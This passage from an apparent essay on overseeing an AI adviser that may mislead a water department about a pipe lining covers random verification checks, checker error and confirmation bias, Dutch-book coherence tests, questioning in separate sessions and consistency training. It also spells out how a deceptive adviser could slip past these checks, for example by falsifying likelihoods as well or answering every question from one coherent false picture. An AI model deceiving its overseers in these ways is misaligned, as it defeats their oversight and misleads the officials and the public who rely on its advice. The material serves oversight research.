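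The top row of the table is the worrying one because a false claim whose checkable consequences are all true passes every check, whichever ones the department draws. Suppose the department starts out thinking the lining is as likely to be safe as not, and that 30% of bad linings would meet all twenty requirements. If it tests all twenty and finds no fault, it should be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 77% sure that the lining is safe, and more tests from the same list can't raise that figure.

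Random checks can also deter lies they would probably miss. If an adviser gains G from a lie that goes unnoticed and loses L when a check exposes it, the adviser can't expect to gain from lying once the chance of exposure reaches G/(G + L). With a 5% chance of exposure, L has to be at least nineteen times G.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) derive such a rule in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, for a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest some of them. To keep everyone honest, the teacher must retest students more often the higher the score they claim, but can retest everyone less often if the penalty for lying is larger. When the penalty is as large as full marks, she must retest half of the students who claim full marks. If the worst she can do is give a liar zero, she must retest everyone who claims full marks, unless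 she is willing to give every student some minimum grade without a test.

A large penalty would in theory make a few checks sufficient, but it would also fall on an honest adviser that makes a mistake. It is also unclear what an AI adviser could lose. If the department's only sanction is to stop using the adviser, and the adviser cares mainly about this one contract, the department has to check more.

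### Learning about things nobody checked

A random check can sometimes reveal what the overseer didn't check. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, show this with the example of a firm hiring a programmer. The candidate knows his mathematical skill x and coding skill y, and wants the firm to think their sum is as high as possible. The firm has time for only one test.

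If the firm always tests mathematics, it learns nothing about his coding. If it lets him choose, he picks his stronger subject, so the firm learns that score and also that the other is lower. But it can learn both exactly:

1. The candidate reports what share of his total skill is mathematical, p = x/(x + y).
2. The firm gives him the mathematics test with probability p and the coding test otherwise.
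3. It works out the untested skill from the tested one and the reported share.

A candidate who scores 0.6 in mathematics and 0.3 in coding reports that mathematics makes up two thirds of their total score. The firm can test either subject and use this share to infer the other score, so it arrives at a total of 0.9 either way.

He might be tempted to claim that he is equally good at both, which means reporting a half. Then half the time the firm sees 0.6 and infers a total of 1.2, and half the time it sees 0.3 and infers 0.6. The average is still 0.9. This holds for any false share q he might report, because his expected total is

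$$q\cdot\frac{x}{q}+(1-q)\cdot\frac{y}{1-q}=x+y$$

The more he exaggerates a skill, the more likely the firm is to test it.

Here lying earns the candidate the same average credit as telling the truth, so he has only a weak reason to be honest. In another version, he states both scores, and the firm tests one, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of the claimed total. The firm treats him as worthless if the test contradicts him. If the same candidate claims 0.6 in both, he gets credit for 1.2 half the time and for nothing the other half, an average of 0.6, when the truth would have earned him 0.9. But this version is harsh on a candidate who is slightly wrong about himself, and an AI adviser is likely to be slightly wrong about many things.

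### When one test isn't enough

Whether the method works depends on how the candidate's payoff combines the two skills. Carroll and Egorov prove that it can always work when the payoff is submodular, meaning that being good at one skill adds no more to the payoff if he is good at the other than if he isn't. It always fails when the payoff is strictly supermodular, meaning that being good at one skill adds more if he is also good at the other.

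To see why, suppose that the lining can be strong or weak and clean or dirty, and that the department can test only one of the two properties. The adviser gains 100 if the department believes that the lining is both strong and clean, and a smaller amount w if it believes that only one is true. An adviser whose lining is strong but dirty can admit this and get w, or claim both and get 100 unless the department tests for cleanliness. So the department has to test for cleanliness with probability at least 1 − w/100. To deter an adviser whose lining is clean but weak from claiming both, it has to test for strength with at least the same probability.

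| Gain if the department believes only one property, w | Needed chance of each test | Sum of the two | Is one test enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30% | 60% | Yes |
| 50 | 50% | 100% | Just |
| 30 | 70% | 140% | No |
| 0 | 100% | 200% | No |

Unfortunately, safety belongs in the bottom row. A city won't buy a lining that poisons the water or one that bursts, however good it is otherwise, so the adviser gains nothing by admitting either fault. The more a decision depends on everything being right, the less the overseer can learn from one random test.

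The result also doesn't help with a property that the department can't test at all. The firm can work out the coding score without testing it, but only because the candidate had to allow for a test. If the chance of a test for fifty-year safety is zero, the same condition requires w to be 100, so the adviser would be honest about that property only if it gained nothing by claiming it.

The overseer also needs to know how the adviser's gain depends on what the overseer believes. A job candidate who wants a higher salary is easy to model, but the department doesn't know what its AI adviser wants.

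### An adviser that always wants a yes

Salespeople want the sale whatever the quality of the product. If the buyer can only say yes or no and can't check anything, talk is useless, because every seller would say whatever sells best. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) shows that talk becomes useful when the buyer can check a single attribute, even though the seller still wants the sale and the buyer can't learn everything.

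The seller tells the buyer which attribute is best, and the buyer checks it and buys only if it is good. The seller has no reason to lie, because pointing the buyer to a bad attribute when another is good would lose the sale. In one of their examples, a product has four attributes, and the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from zero to four. Each good attribute is worth 1 to the buyer. At a price of 1.5, the two ways of choosing the check compare as follows.

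| | Buyer picks an attribute at random | Buyer checks the one the seller names |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale | 50% | 80% |
| Average number of good attributes after a pass | 3 | 2.5 |
| Average number of good attributes after a failure | 1 | 0 |
| Share of purchases worth less than the price | 10% | 25% |
| Buyer's average gain | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The buyer does slightly better on average by following the seller's tip, mostly because she misses fewer good products. But she also buys more bad ones, since a product with only one good attribute now sells every time. If the price were above about 1.67, she would do better ignoring the tip and checking one of the other attributes. The seller could still persuade her by naming the best two or three attributes and letting her pick among them.

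So when the adviser suggested the test, the department should give less weight to a pass and more weight to a failure. If the lining fails a test chosen by the adviser who recommended it, it would probably do no better on other tests.

Ball and Gao also prove that with one check, however the seller and the buyer talk, a product with j − 1 good attributes must sell at least (j − 1)/j times as often as one with j. With twenty requirements, a lining that meets nineteen therefore gets approved at least 95% as often as one that meets them all. Talk can affect which requirement gets checked, but it can't make one check much better at finding a single fault.

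### Who should pick the test

Laboratory experiments suggest it can matter surprisingly little who chooses what gets checked. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, had 192 people play a card game at the University of Nottingham. In each of thirty rounds, a sender saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver saw one of the cards and accepted or rejected the hand. The receiver earned a point for accepting a hand that added up to at least 11 or rejecting one that didn't, while the sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted. Depending on the session, either the receiver or the sender chose which card the receiver saw.

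Most senders lied when it could help them. They reported fewer than 20% of bad hands truthfully. When they held a bad hand with one high card, they usually told the truth about the high card and exaggerated the low one.

| | Receiver chooses the card | Sender chooses the card |
|---|---|---|
| How often the choice fell on the card with the higher value (claimed value if the receiver chose, true value if the sender did) | 65% | 96% |
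| How often the receiver saw that the sender had lied about the card | 30% | under 4% |
| How often the receiver accepted when the sender claimed a good hand | 62% | 60% |

Receivers who chose which card to check caught far more lies than those whose sender chose, but they earned about the same. A sender who picks the card shows his best one, and a receiver who knows this can demand a higher value. In theory, she can do no better than to accept only when the card is at least 7, which gives the right answer for 66 of the 81 possible hands, compared with 45 if she rejects every hand. Real receivers did worse than the theoretical best in both versions. For example, when the sender showed them a 6, they accepted more than 40% of the time, although they should have refused. In a later version of the study, *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023)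 added a treatment in which the receiver saw no card, and found that seeing evidence helped receivers.

The department should not let its adviser pick the tests. One high card is good evidence that the sum of two cards is high, but a lining that meets nineteen requirements can still be unsafe because it fails one. The adviser will never pick the test that the lining fails. The senders also couldn't change their cards, whereas a manufacturer that knows the test can prepare the samples for it.

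### Review as an interactive proof

We have assumed so far that every check gives the right result. But people misread thermometers and overlook hairline cracks, and the more checks a review needs, the more chances they have to make such mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyze the effect of such errors in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They borrow the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover and decides whether to believe its claim. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person.

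The running example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser writes down every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, before the model produces any more output. She then picks requirements at random, checks each against the original records, and rejects the claim if any check fails.

The score starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check. With twenty requirements and a perfect checker, this probability is 0.95, so each pass multiplies the score by about 1.05. The organiser accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she is willing to take of accepting a false claim. For a 5% risk the score has to reach 20, which takes 59 passes, the same number as in the table of random checks. Zhang and colleagues prove that the risk stays below δ however the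 model answers, even if the organiser decides when to stop as she goes along.

If she carries out each check correctly only with probability c, some passes will be her own mistakes, so each pass is worth less. The highest chance that a false claim passes becomes

$$1-c\left(1-0.95\right)$$

A true claim is then also less likely to pass, because one mistaken failure is enough to reject it. If the model always supplies the right records, a true claim passes all n checks with probability at least cⁿ.

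| Chance that she carries out a check correctly, c | Passes needed for a 5% risk | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 59 | 94% |
| 99% | 60 | 55% |
| 90% | 66 | 0.1% |

A checker who is right 99% of the time might still reject nearly half of all true claims if each claim must pass sixty checks. Adding checks to keep out more false claims makes this worse. People also make more mistakes as they tire, and when total time is fixed, more checks leave less time for each.

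One remedy is to choose checks that are more likely to catch an error. Zhang and colleagues use the example of checking whether a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. A shortcut from the 1970s uses a random string of zeros and ones to compare the two sides, and a wrong answer fails it at least half the time, wherever the error is. With five such checks, the risk of accepting a wrong answer is at most 3.3%, and the chance of accepting a right one is at least 91%. Four checks would miss a 5% target for accepting wrong answers, and six would miss a 90% target for accepting right ones. Redoing the whole multiplication once would leave a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong answer, because the person checking might make a mistake. These figures assume rates of human error that nobody has measured.

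This gives the department a reason to prefer tests that would reveal many different faults. Running water at full pressure through a lined section of an old main for three months tests adhesion, flexibility and chlorine resistance together.

A checker will also want to follow up anything that looks odd, but the model's answers can steer those questions towards harmless places. Zhang and colleagues allow follow-ups as long as a fixed share of the checks stays random, and give credit only for that share. With a hundred requirements and a checker who is right 90% of the time, the organiser needs 332 passes if every check is random, and 1,663 if one in five is. If she has time for only twenty checks, she can never accept the schedule, even if it is perfect.

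They also tried a looser kind of review, in which one language model questioned another as it saw fit and then accepted or rejected the answer. On 198 difficult science questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 15% of the wrong initial answers from the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67% of the right ones. On 513 harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. A different pair of models did better on the same questions. No people took part, and the reviewing model followed no set procedure, so the results don't test the theory. But they suggest that a reviewer who asks whatever seems sensible can stop being useful when the subject is too hard for it.

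The guarantee also covers only the listed requirements, so it leaves open whether a lining that meets all twenty will last fifty years.

### Checkers who expect the adviser to be right

The table above assumes that people are equally likely to make a mistake whether or not a requirement holds. In practice, someone who has heard from a usually reliable adviser that the lining is fine may be more likely to overlook a crack than to imagine one. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who judged a language model's answers knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

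In one study, 192 people judged answers to questions outside their expertise. The model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the people read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In another study, people could research the model's answers online, and some also had guidance from the model on how to check its claims. With or without this guidance, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, including the wrong ones.

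Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The earlier success may have come partly from people answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy would be little help to an overseer who knows less than her adviser about all the relevant questions.

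The models in these studies are old, and judging an answer to a quiz question is different from reading a pressure gauge. But even a modest bias of this kind would greatly change the calculation. Suppose a checker always recognises a requirement that the lining meets, but notices only 60% of the failures she looks at. With one failed requirement in twenty, each random check exposes a failure with probability 3% instead of 5%. The risk that a bad lining passes 59 checks is then about 17%, and it takes 99 checks to bring that risk back to 5%. Her average accuracy would hide the problem. She would score 98%, because 19 of every 20 checks are on requirements that the lining meets.

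The department can reduce the bias by not telling the laboratory which lining the adviser recommended or what result it predicted. It can measure the remaining bias by secretly mixing samples with known faults in with the real ones and counting how many the inspectors find. If they miss four in ten, the department needs 99 clean checks instead of the planned 59.

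## Checking related claims against one another

Laboratory tests are slow and cover only the requirements that somebody thought to list. The department can also ask its adviser several related questions and see whether the answers could all be right together. This takes minutes, and it works on claims nobody can check, because the department compares the answers only with one another.

If the adviser gives the lining a 70% chance of being safe for fifty years and later gives it a 60% chance of being safe for thirty, at least one number is wrong, since anything that is safe for fifty years is safe for thirty. The department can see this without waiting for either date. It can't tell which number is wrong, though, and consistent answers may all be false.

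### Bets that can't lose

A stated probability can serve as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. At the adviser's prices, a bettor can buy a thirty-year ticket for 0.60 and sell a fifty-year ticket for 0.70. She starts 0.10 ahead, and if she has to pay out on the fifty-year ticket, she collects the same amount on the thirty-year one. A set of bets that makes money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that stated probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

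The easy direction of the theorem starts with numbers that all come from one probability distribution. Every ticket then costs what it pays on average, so any set of bets breaks even on average and can't win in every outcome. For the other direction, each set of stated numbers can be treated as a point in space. The coherent sets form a convex region, one without dents, so a flat surface can separate the region from any point outside it. The tilt of that surface gives the stakes for a Dutch book.

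Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of probabilities is. They look for the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee herself:

1. List the events, each with its stated probability pᵢ.
2. List every outcome that the events can tell apart, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Give each event a stake bᵢ, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them, with sizes that add up to at most 1.
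4. Pick the stakes that make the profit in the worst outcome as large as possible.

$$\max_{|b_1|+\dots+|b_n|\,\le\,1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. In one of their examples, a model forecast a stock's next-day return, in units of its usual daily variation. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. The best bet stakes a third on each event, buying the two narrow ranges and selling the wide one.

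| Where the return falls | Profit on the two narrow ranges | Profit on the wide range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In either narrow range | +0.0722 | −0.0611 | +0.0111 |
| Outside both | −0.2611 | +0.2722 | +0.0111 |

The figure of 0.0111 also measures how far the numbers are from being consistent. Raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 removes the contradiction, and no smaller set of changes would. In the pipe example, the sure profit is 0.05 per unit staked, and moving both numbers to 65% removes the contradiction.

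The linear program finds every contradiction in the numbers it receives. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that if the program finds no profit, no further test of the same numbers can show them to be incoherent. Asking about more events can raise the sure profit but never lower it. Long lists of claims are hard to check because even twenty yes-or-no requirements can combine in more than a million ways. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that checking full coherence is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that stays fast as the list grows. In practice, an overseer therefore checks small groups of closely related claims.

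### From the heat test to the fifty-year claim

For the lining, the adviser can state four numbers: the chance that the lining is safe for fifty years, the chance that the test pipes will pass, and the chance that they will pass if the lining is safe and if it isn't. Whatever the adviser believes, these numbers have to satisfy

$$P(E)=P(C)\,P(E\mid C)+P(\text{not-}C)\,P(E\mid \text{not-}C)$$

With the recorded likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.3, this becomes P(E) = 0.3 + 0.6 × P(C). The forecast for the heat test therefore fixes the probability of the claim that nobody can check:

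$$P(C)=\frac{P(E)-P(E\mid \text{not-}C)}{k}=\frac{P(E)-0.3}{0.6}$$

Suppose an adviser privately gives the lining a 25% chance of being safe but tells the department 75%. Its honest forecast for the heat test is 0.45, but anyone who puts 0.45 into the formula gets 25%. To match its 75% claim, it has to forecast 0.75, and the laboratory's result in November will show how good that forecast was.

Under the Brier score, an adviser that believes p and states q expects to score

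$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

so lying costs it (q − p)², here 0.3² = 0.09. In general, moving the stated probability of C by an amount d costs (kd)², which shrinks quickly as the link gets weaker.

| Likelihoods if C is true and if it is false | Honest forecast for E | Forecast that fits the lie | Expected Brier loss | Similar cases needed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.09 | about 11 |
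| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.0025 | about 400 |

The last column shows how many forecasts of this kind the department would need for the gap between forecast and observed frequency to reach twice its standard error. How large a lie is worth telling depends on what the adviser gains by it.

The department could even calculate the probability of the fifty-year claim without asking the adviser about it, by taking the likelihoods from the laboratory and asking the adviser only for a forecast of the heat test. A forecast of 0.95 would imply that the lining is more than 100% likely to be safe, so either the forecast or a likelihood would have to be wrong.

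This shortcut assumes that the adviser's forecast depends only on its view of the lining. If the adviser also knows that a worker sprayed the samples badly, it will forecast a low chance of passing even if it is sure that the lining is sound, and the formula will wrongly imply that it doubts the lining. The likelihoods have to be based on the same facts as the forecast.

### Lying about the likelihoods too

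If the adviser also supplies the likelihoods, it can tell the same lie without penalty. It still claims that the lining has a 75% chance of being safe and gives its honest forecast of 0.45 for the heat test, but it says that a safe lining would pass only 50% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. The four numbers then agree, because 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.45.

This lie also makes a failed test seem less informative than the adviser believes it is. A failure should lower the department's confidence only from 75% to 68% under the adviser's false numbers, while the adviser's private confidence would drop from 25% to under 5%.

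The laboratory needs to measure how often both bad and safe linings pass the test. If it measures only the bad ones, the adviser can still understate how often safe ones pass. Once it has measured both, the adviser can't change its claim about the fifty years without also changing its forecast for the test.

The choice of questions matters for the same reason. If the department asks for the chance that the lining is safe and for the two likelihoods, but not for a forecast of the test, the adviser can give any three probabilities without contradicting itself. Each added question whose answer can be calculated from the others takes away some of this freedom.

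### How well language models agree with themselves

Even an honest adviser will sometimes contradict itself, so the department needs to know how much inconsistency to expect from an honest model. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the identity in the last two sections on seven current models. Each model read some records, such as an inspection log, and estimated the chance of an event, the chance of each hidden cause, and the chance of the event given each cause. Potash asked each question in a separate call, so the model never saw its other answers, and then compared the direct estimate of the event's chance with the estimate implied by the other answers.

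The gaps are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that appeared only with some wordings from those that appeared with all three.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Clearly above zero? | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | 400 |
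| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | No | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | Yes | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | No | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | Yes | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | No | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | Yes | 1,100 |

The persistent gap gives more weight to large contradictions, so it can be larger than the average gap. This is the case for DeepSeek, which was exact on most questions and badly off on a few. The models that reasoned longest weren't the most consistent. All seven were nearly consistent on simple calculations where the records stated every probability. The gaps grew when the records gave only verbal descriptions or when a claim depended on several linked facts, and Gemini and Haiku had especially large gaps when both were true. DeepSeek had persistent gaps even when the records gave every number. An adviser on pipes would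 constantly have to combine linked facts from verbal descriptions.

Suppose an adviser inflates the fifty-year claim from 25% to 75% but answers the other three questions honestly. With the strong test, this leaves a gap of 30 points, far larger than the typical gap of any of these models. With the weak test, it leaves a gap of only 5 points, which is smaller than the average gap of Gemini, GLM or Haiku (6 to 9 points near 50%), so the department couldn't tell the lie from ordinary inconsistency.

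Within every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the estimate built from the parts went with less accurate answers, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, because two estimates of the same thing can't be far apart unless at least one is far from the truth. But the gap didn't show which estimate was less accurate. On the questions with the largest gaps, Gemini's direct answer was usually the worse of the two, while for Haiku and DeepSeek it was usually the estimate built from the parts.

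Andrews and Sarkar used their betting measure to compare fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date, they showed each model the previous sixty daily returns and asked separately about 14 events that depended on the next day's return. The sure profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making a typical set of Mistral's answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

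The models' accuracy differed much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. That may be partly because nobody can predict very well how a stock will do the next day. Even so, the rankings by coherence and by accuracy nearly matched, with a correlation of 0.91. The sure profit also separated the models better. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy.

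GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself more when the events had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar compared two kinds of eight-question sets, which differed only in that one kind included all the parts of a larger event, so the parts had to add up to the whole. Including all the parts raised the sure profit by about 0.001 when the questions concerned two stocks and by 0.002 when they concerned two days, which are large increases for a model whose usual sure profit was 0.002. The model also gave incoherent answers about returns two, five and ten years ahead, with sure profits of 0.007 to 0.008. Anyone can check the coherence of those forecasts now, years before their accuracy is known.

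The idea of judging forecasters before the results are in comes from earlier work. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ten logical rules and measured violations in two ways. Their arbitrage metric is also a bettor's sure profit, but the prices move as she trades, so it is stricter about probabilities near 0 and 1. If a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the arbitrage metric is about 0.010. If it gives them 89% and 1%, the metric is about 0.057, although the linear program gives 0.05 in both cases. This strictness suits a department that cares whether the chance of poisoning is 1% or 11%. Their frequentist metric measures how many standard deviations the answers are from those of a forecaster that samples possible futures from a single picture of the world.

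They then checked whether more consistent forecasters had better Brier scores, using questions from forecasting websites and others written from news articles.

| Rule | Websites: arbitrage | Websites: frequentist | News: arbitrage | News: frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| P(C) × P(E given C) = P(C and E) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
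| The identity that links P(E) to P(C) | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The positive correlations mean that forecasters with more violations had larger errors. Violations of some rules predicted accuracy well, but violations of the identity we need for the pipes did so in only one column of four. The comparison covered few forecasters, and as Paleka and colleagues say, part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Even if the identity ranks forecasters poorly, it can still expose a liar whose answers don't fit together.

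These studies show that a contradiction is decent evidence that something is wrong with an answer. But none of them included a model with an incentive to mislead, so they don't show how often a deceptive model would contradict itself.

### Asking in separate sessions

Investigators question witnesses separately so that the witnesses can't match their stories. An overseer can easily do the same with an AI adviser by putting each question to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the other questions. An adviser that remembers its earlier answers or sees the questions together can make its answers agree, whether or not it is honest.

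When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one request, the contradictions almost vanished, and those that remained were about as large as rounding would produce. A department that asks for everything on one form will therefore get consistent answers but learn little from their consistency.

Separate sessions make honest models less consistent too. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to some requests, and most of these notes increased contradictions. One mentioned that the person asking had a phone battery at 70%, another that she'd had coffee. The largest increases came from a note that she felt optimistic about the stock and one in which she guessed 70% while admitting that she knew little about forecasting.

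Repeating the question may not help, since GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five tries 95% of the time. Averaging answers over different wordings works better for some models than others. In Potash's test, GLM's gaps scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging would remove much of them, but Gemini's gaps mostly remained. The department should first measure how large the gaps are on matters where its adviser has no reason to lie, using several wordings, and then look for contradictions well beyond those gaps.

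Dragonevskiy found a similar effect in small models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models' probabilities were usually close to coherent within a single question format, but they often differed for the same claim between a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. If these probabilities were betting prices, buying at the lower one and selling at the higher one would give an average sure profit of 0.02 to 0.15 per unit staked, depending on the model.

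He explains how training on human text could cause this. If authors who disagree about a claim also write in different styles, a model that imitates them perfectly will change its answer with the style of the question. It does so because style is evidence about who wrote a text, even though the way an official words her question is not evidence about pipes.

The department can use the same comparison to look for flattery by asking about the lining twice, once as an official who has already praised it in public and once as an official who would rather replace the pipes. If the adviser gives 80% to the first and 60% to the second, it is fitting its answers to the person. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this kind of fault is hard to find by checking one conversation at a time, because each answer can look reasonable on its own.

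Asking about related claims in separate sessions catches only an adviser that fails to work out how they are connected. In Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein's 2012 model, a listener's questions can expose people who invent a story, but only because those people have a limited ability to find a set of answers that will pass. An AI system that can compute 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 isn't limited in that way. The department can make the connection harder to notice by asking for the heat test forecast among many forecasts about other materials, without mentioning the fifty years or the purchase, but a capable adviser may still guess what the question is for.

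### When developers train models to be consistent

Several researchers want developers to train models for consistency directly. Pres and colleagues propose rewarding a model for answers that fit together across related questions, instead of grading each answer alone. Andrews proposes using the bettor's sure profit as the penalty, since it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers and is zero only when the probabilities are coherent. The research organisation LawZero is designing a system called Scientist AI, whose training would penalise inconsistent probabilities for different explanations of the same data.

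*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) tried to find which statements a model represents as true by searching its internal activity for a signal that behaves as truth should. The method looked for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. It also rewarded confidence, to rule out directions that give 50% to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy that requirement equally well. For example, a signal could label a statement true and its negation false whenever the question mentions iron, and do the reverse otherwise. Its answers would always be confident and consistent with each other. In their experiments, methods of this kind often picked up the most prominent feature instead of the model's knowledge.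 They expected later methods to have the same problem.

Consistency without accuracy has also appeared in training. Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on factual questions while penalising it for the profit a bettor could make from its contradictions. Two of the four runs became consistent at the expense of accuracy. In some of the failures the model answered 50% to everything, and in others it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

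Adding a Brier score on claims of known truth mostly fixed this. Eight of ten runs did not collapse. The median contradiction between a claim and its negation fell to 0.0015, from 0.28 in models trained on the facts alone, and accuracy stayed at about 85%. In a larger model, one run of four still collapsed. The work covers only small models and simple template questions, and it has had no outside review. But Pres and colleagues also recommend, on general grounds, combining any reward for consistency with a score against the truth.

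When two of a model's answers conflict, training it to be consistent doesn't favour the true one. *Self-CTRL* (2026), an experiment by some of the same researchers as the position paper, trains a model so that its stated rules predict its behaviour. If a model says it would refuse a request and then complies, training can make it either refuse or loosen the rule. Similarly, if an adviser says the lining is 75% likely to be safe but forecasts 0.45 for the heat test, training for consistency could lower the claim to 25%, or it could raise the forecast to 0.75 and teach the adviser to support its lie. Scoring the forecast against the laboratory's result pushes towards the lower claim. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training for consistency made a deliberately flawed test model more sycophantic.

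Others repair the forecasts after the model has made them. The simplest repair changes the numbers as little as possible to make them consistent, but this can make a correct forecast wrong. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) describe a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The simple repair sets both to 45%. If the true figures were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was correct until the repair. The total squared error still falls, from 0.040 to 0.025. Dragonevskiy proves that a repair of this kind improves the total Brier score whatever happens, but the improvement can come entirely from one of the forecasts.

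Yuan and colleagues instead trained a language model to read the forecaster's reasoning for a group of related questions and revise the probabilities together. On 1,587 questions, with GPT-5.1 as the forecaster, this improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and shrank the contradictions by 82% to 90%. The simple repair removed all the contradictions but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Without the written reasoning, the trained model improved the score by 2.7%, no better than the simple repair.

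That is a good result for forecasters trying to be right, but a strategic adviser can write its reasoning to steer the repair. Any repair also destroys evidence. Suppose the adviser says 75% for the lining and 0.45 for the test, with the likelihoods fixed at 0.9 and 0.3. The simple repair changes these to about 62% and 0.67. The department would see two numbers that agree, both well above what the adviser believes, and no sign that the adviser had contradicted itself. The department should run its checks on the original answers and keep them.

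Training a model to be consistent can make consistency checks less informative. Inconsistency has predicted error in models not trained to be consistent, but Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency can improve at it without becoming more accurate. They built a forecaster that adjusted its answers using one or two of their consistency rules. It became more consistent under those rules, but not reliably under others, and its forecasts didn't reliably improve.

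So an overseer should keep some kinds of question out of training, test the model on those, and ask what the developer rewarded. There is more reason to trust a model that became consistent by training on real outcomes than one that trained on consistency alone. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which training on outcomes reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' rules, even though the model wasn't trained to follow them.

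Training for consistency could help the department by making honest advisers less muddled. If the ordinary gap in their answers fell from 6 points to 1, a lie that leaves a gap of 5 points would stand out. But the same training would also teach a dishonest adviser to leave no gap.

### The coherent liar

A set of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still be wrong about everything. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody can construct a set of bets that guarantees it a loss (a Dutch book), because all its probabilities come from a single, absurd picture of the world. Dragonevskiy makes the same point about a flat-earther whose beliefs all follow from a flat earth.

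A dishonest adviser can use such a picture without believing it. It doesn't have to remember what it told other officials, because every copy can answer each question as someone who believed in the lining would. Its answers, like an honest adviser's, will then agree across sessions because they all follow from the same picture. Farquhar and colleagues suspected that it would be hard to distinguish what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know, and it is just as hard for someone who can see only the answers.

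Even when an adviser's false claims are consistent with one another, they still imply forecasts that can be checked. An adviser that privately gives the lining a 25% chance of being safe, but claims to be certain that it is, must forecast 0.9 for the heat test. That worsens its expected Brier score by 0.2, more than twice as much as claiming 75% would. If the department has measured the likelihoods itself and scores the forecast, the adviser's expected score gets worse the further its claim is from its private estimate.

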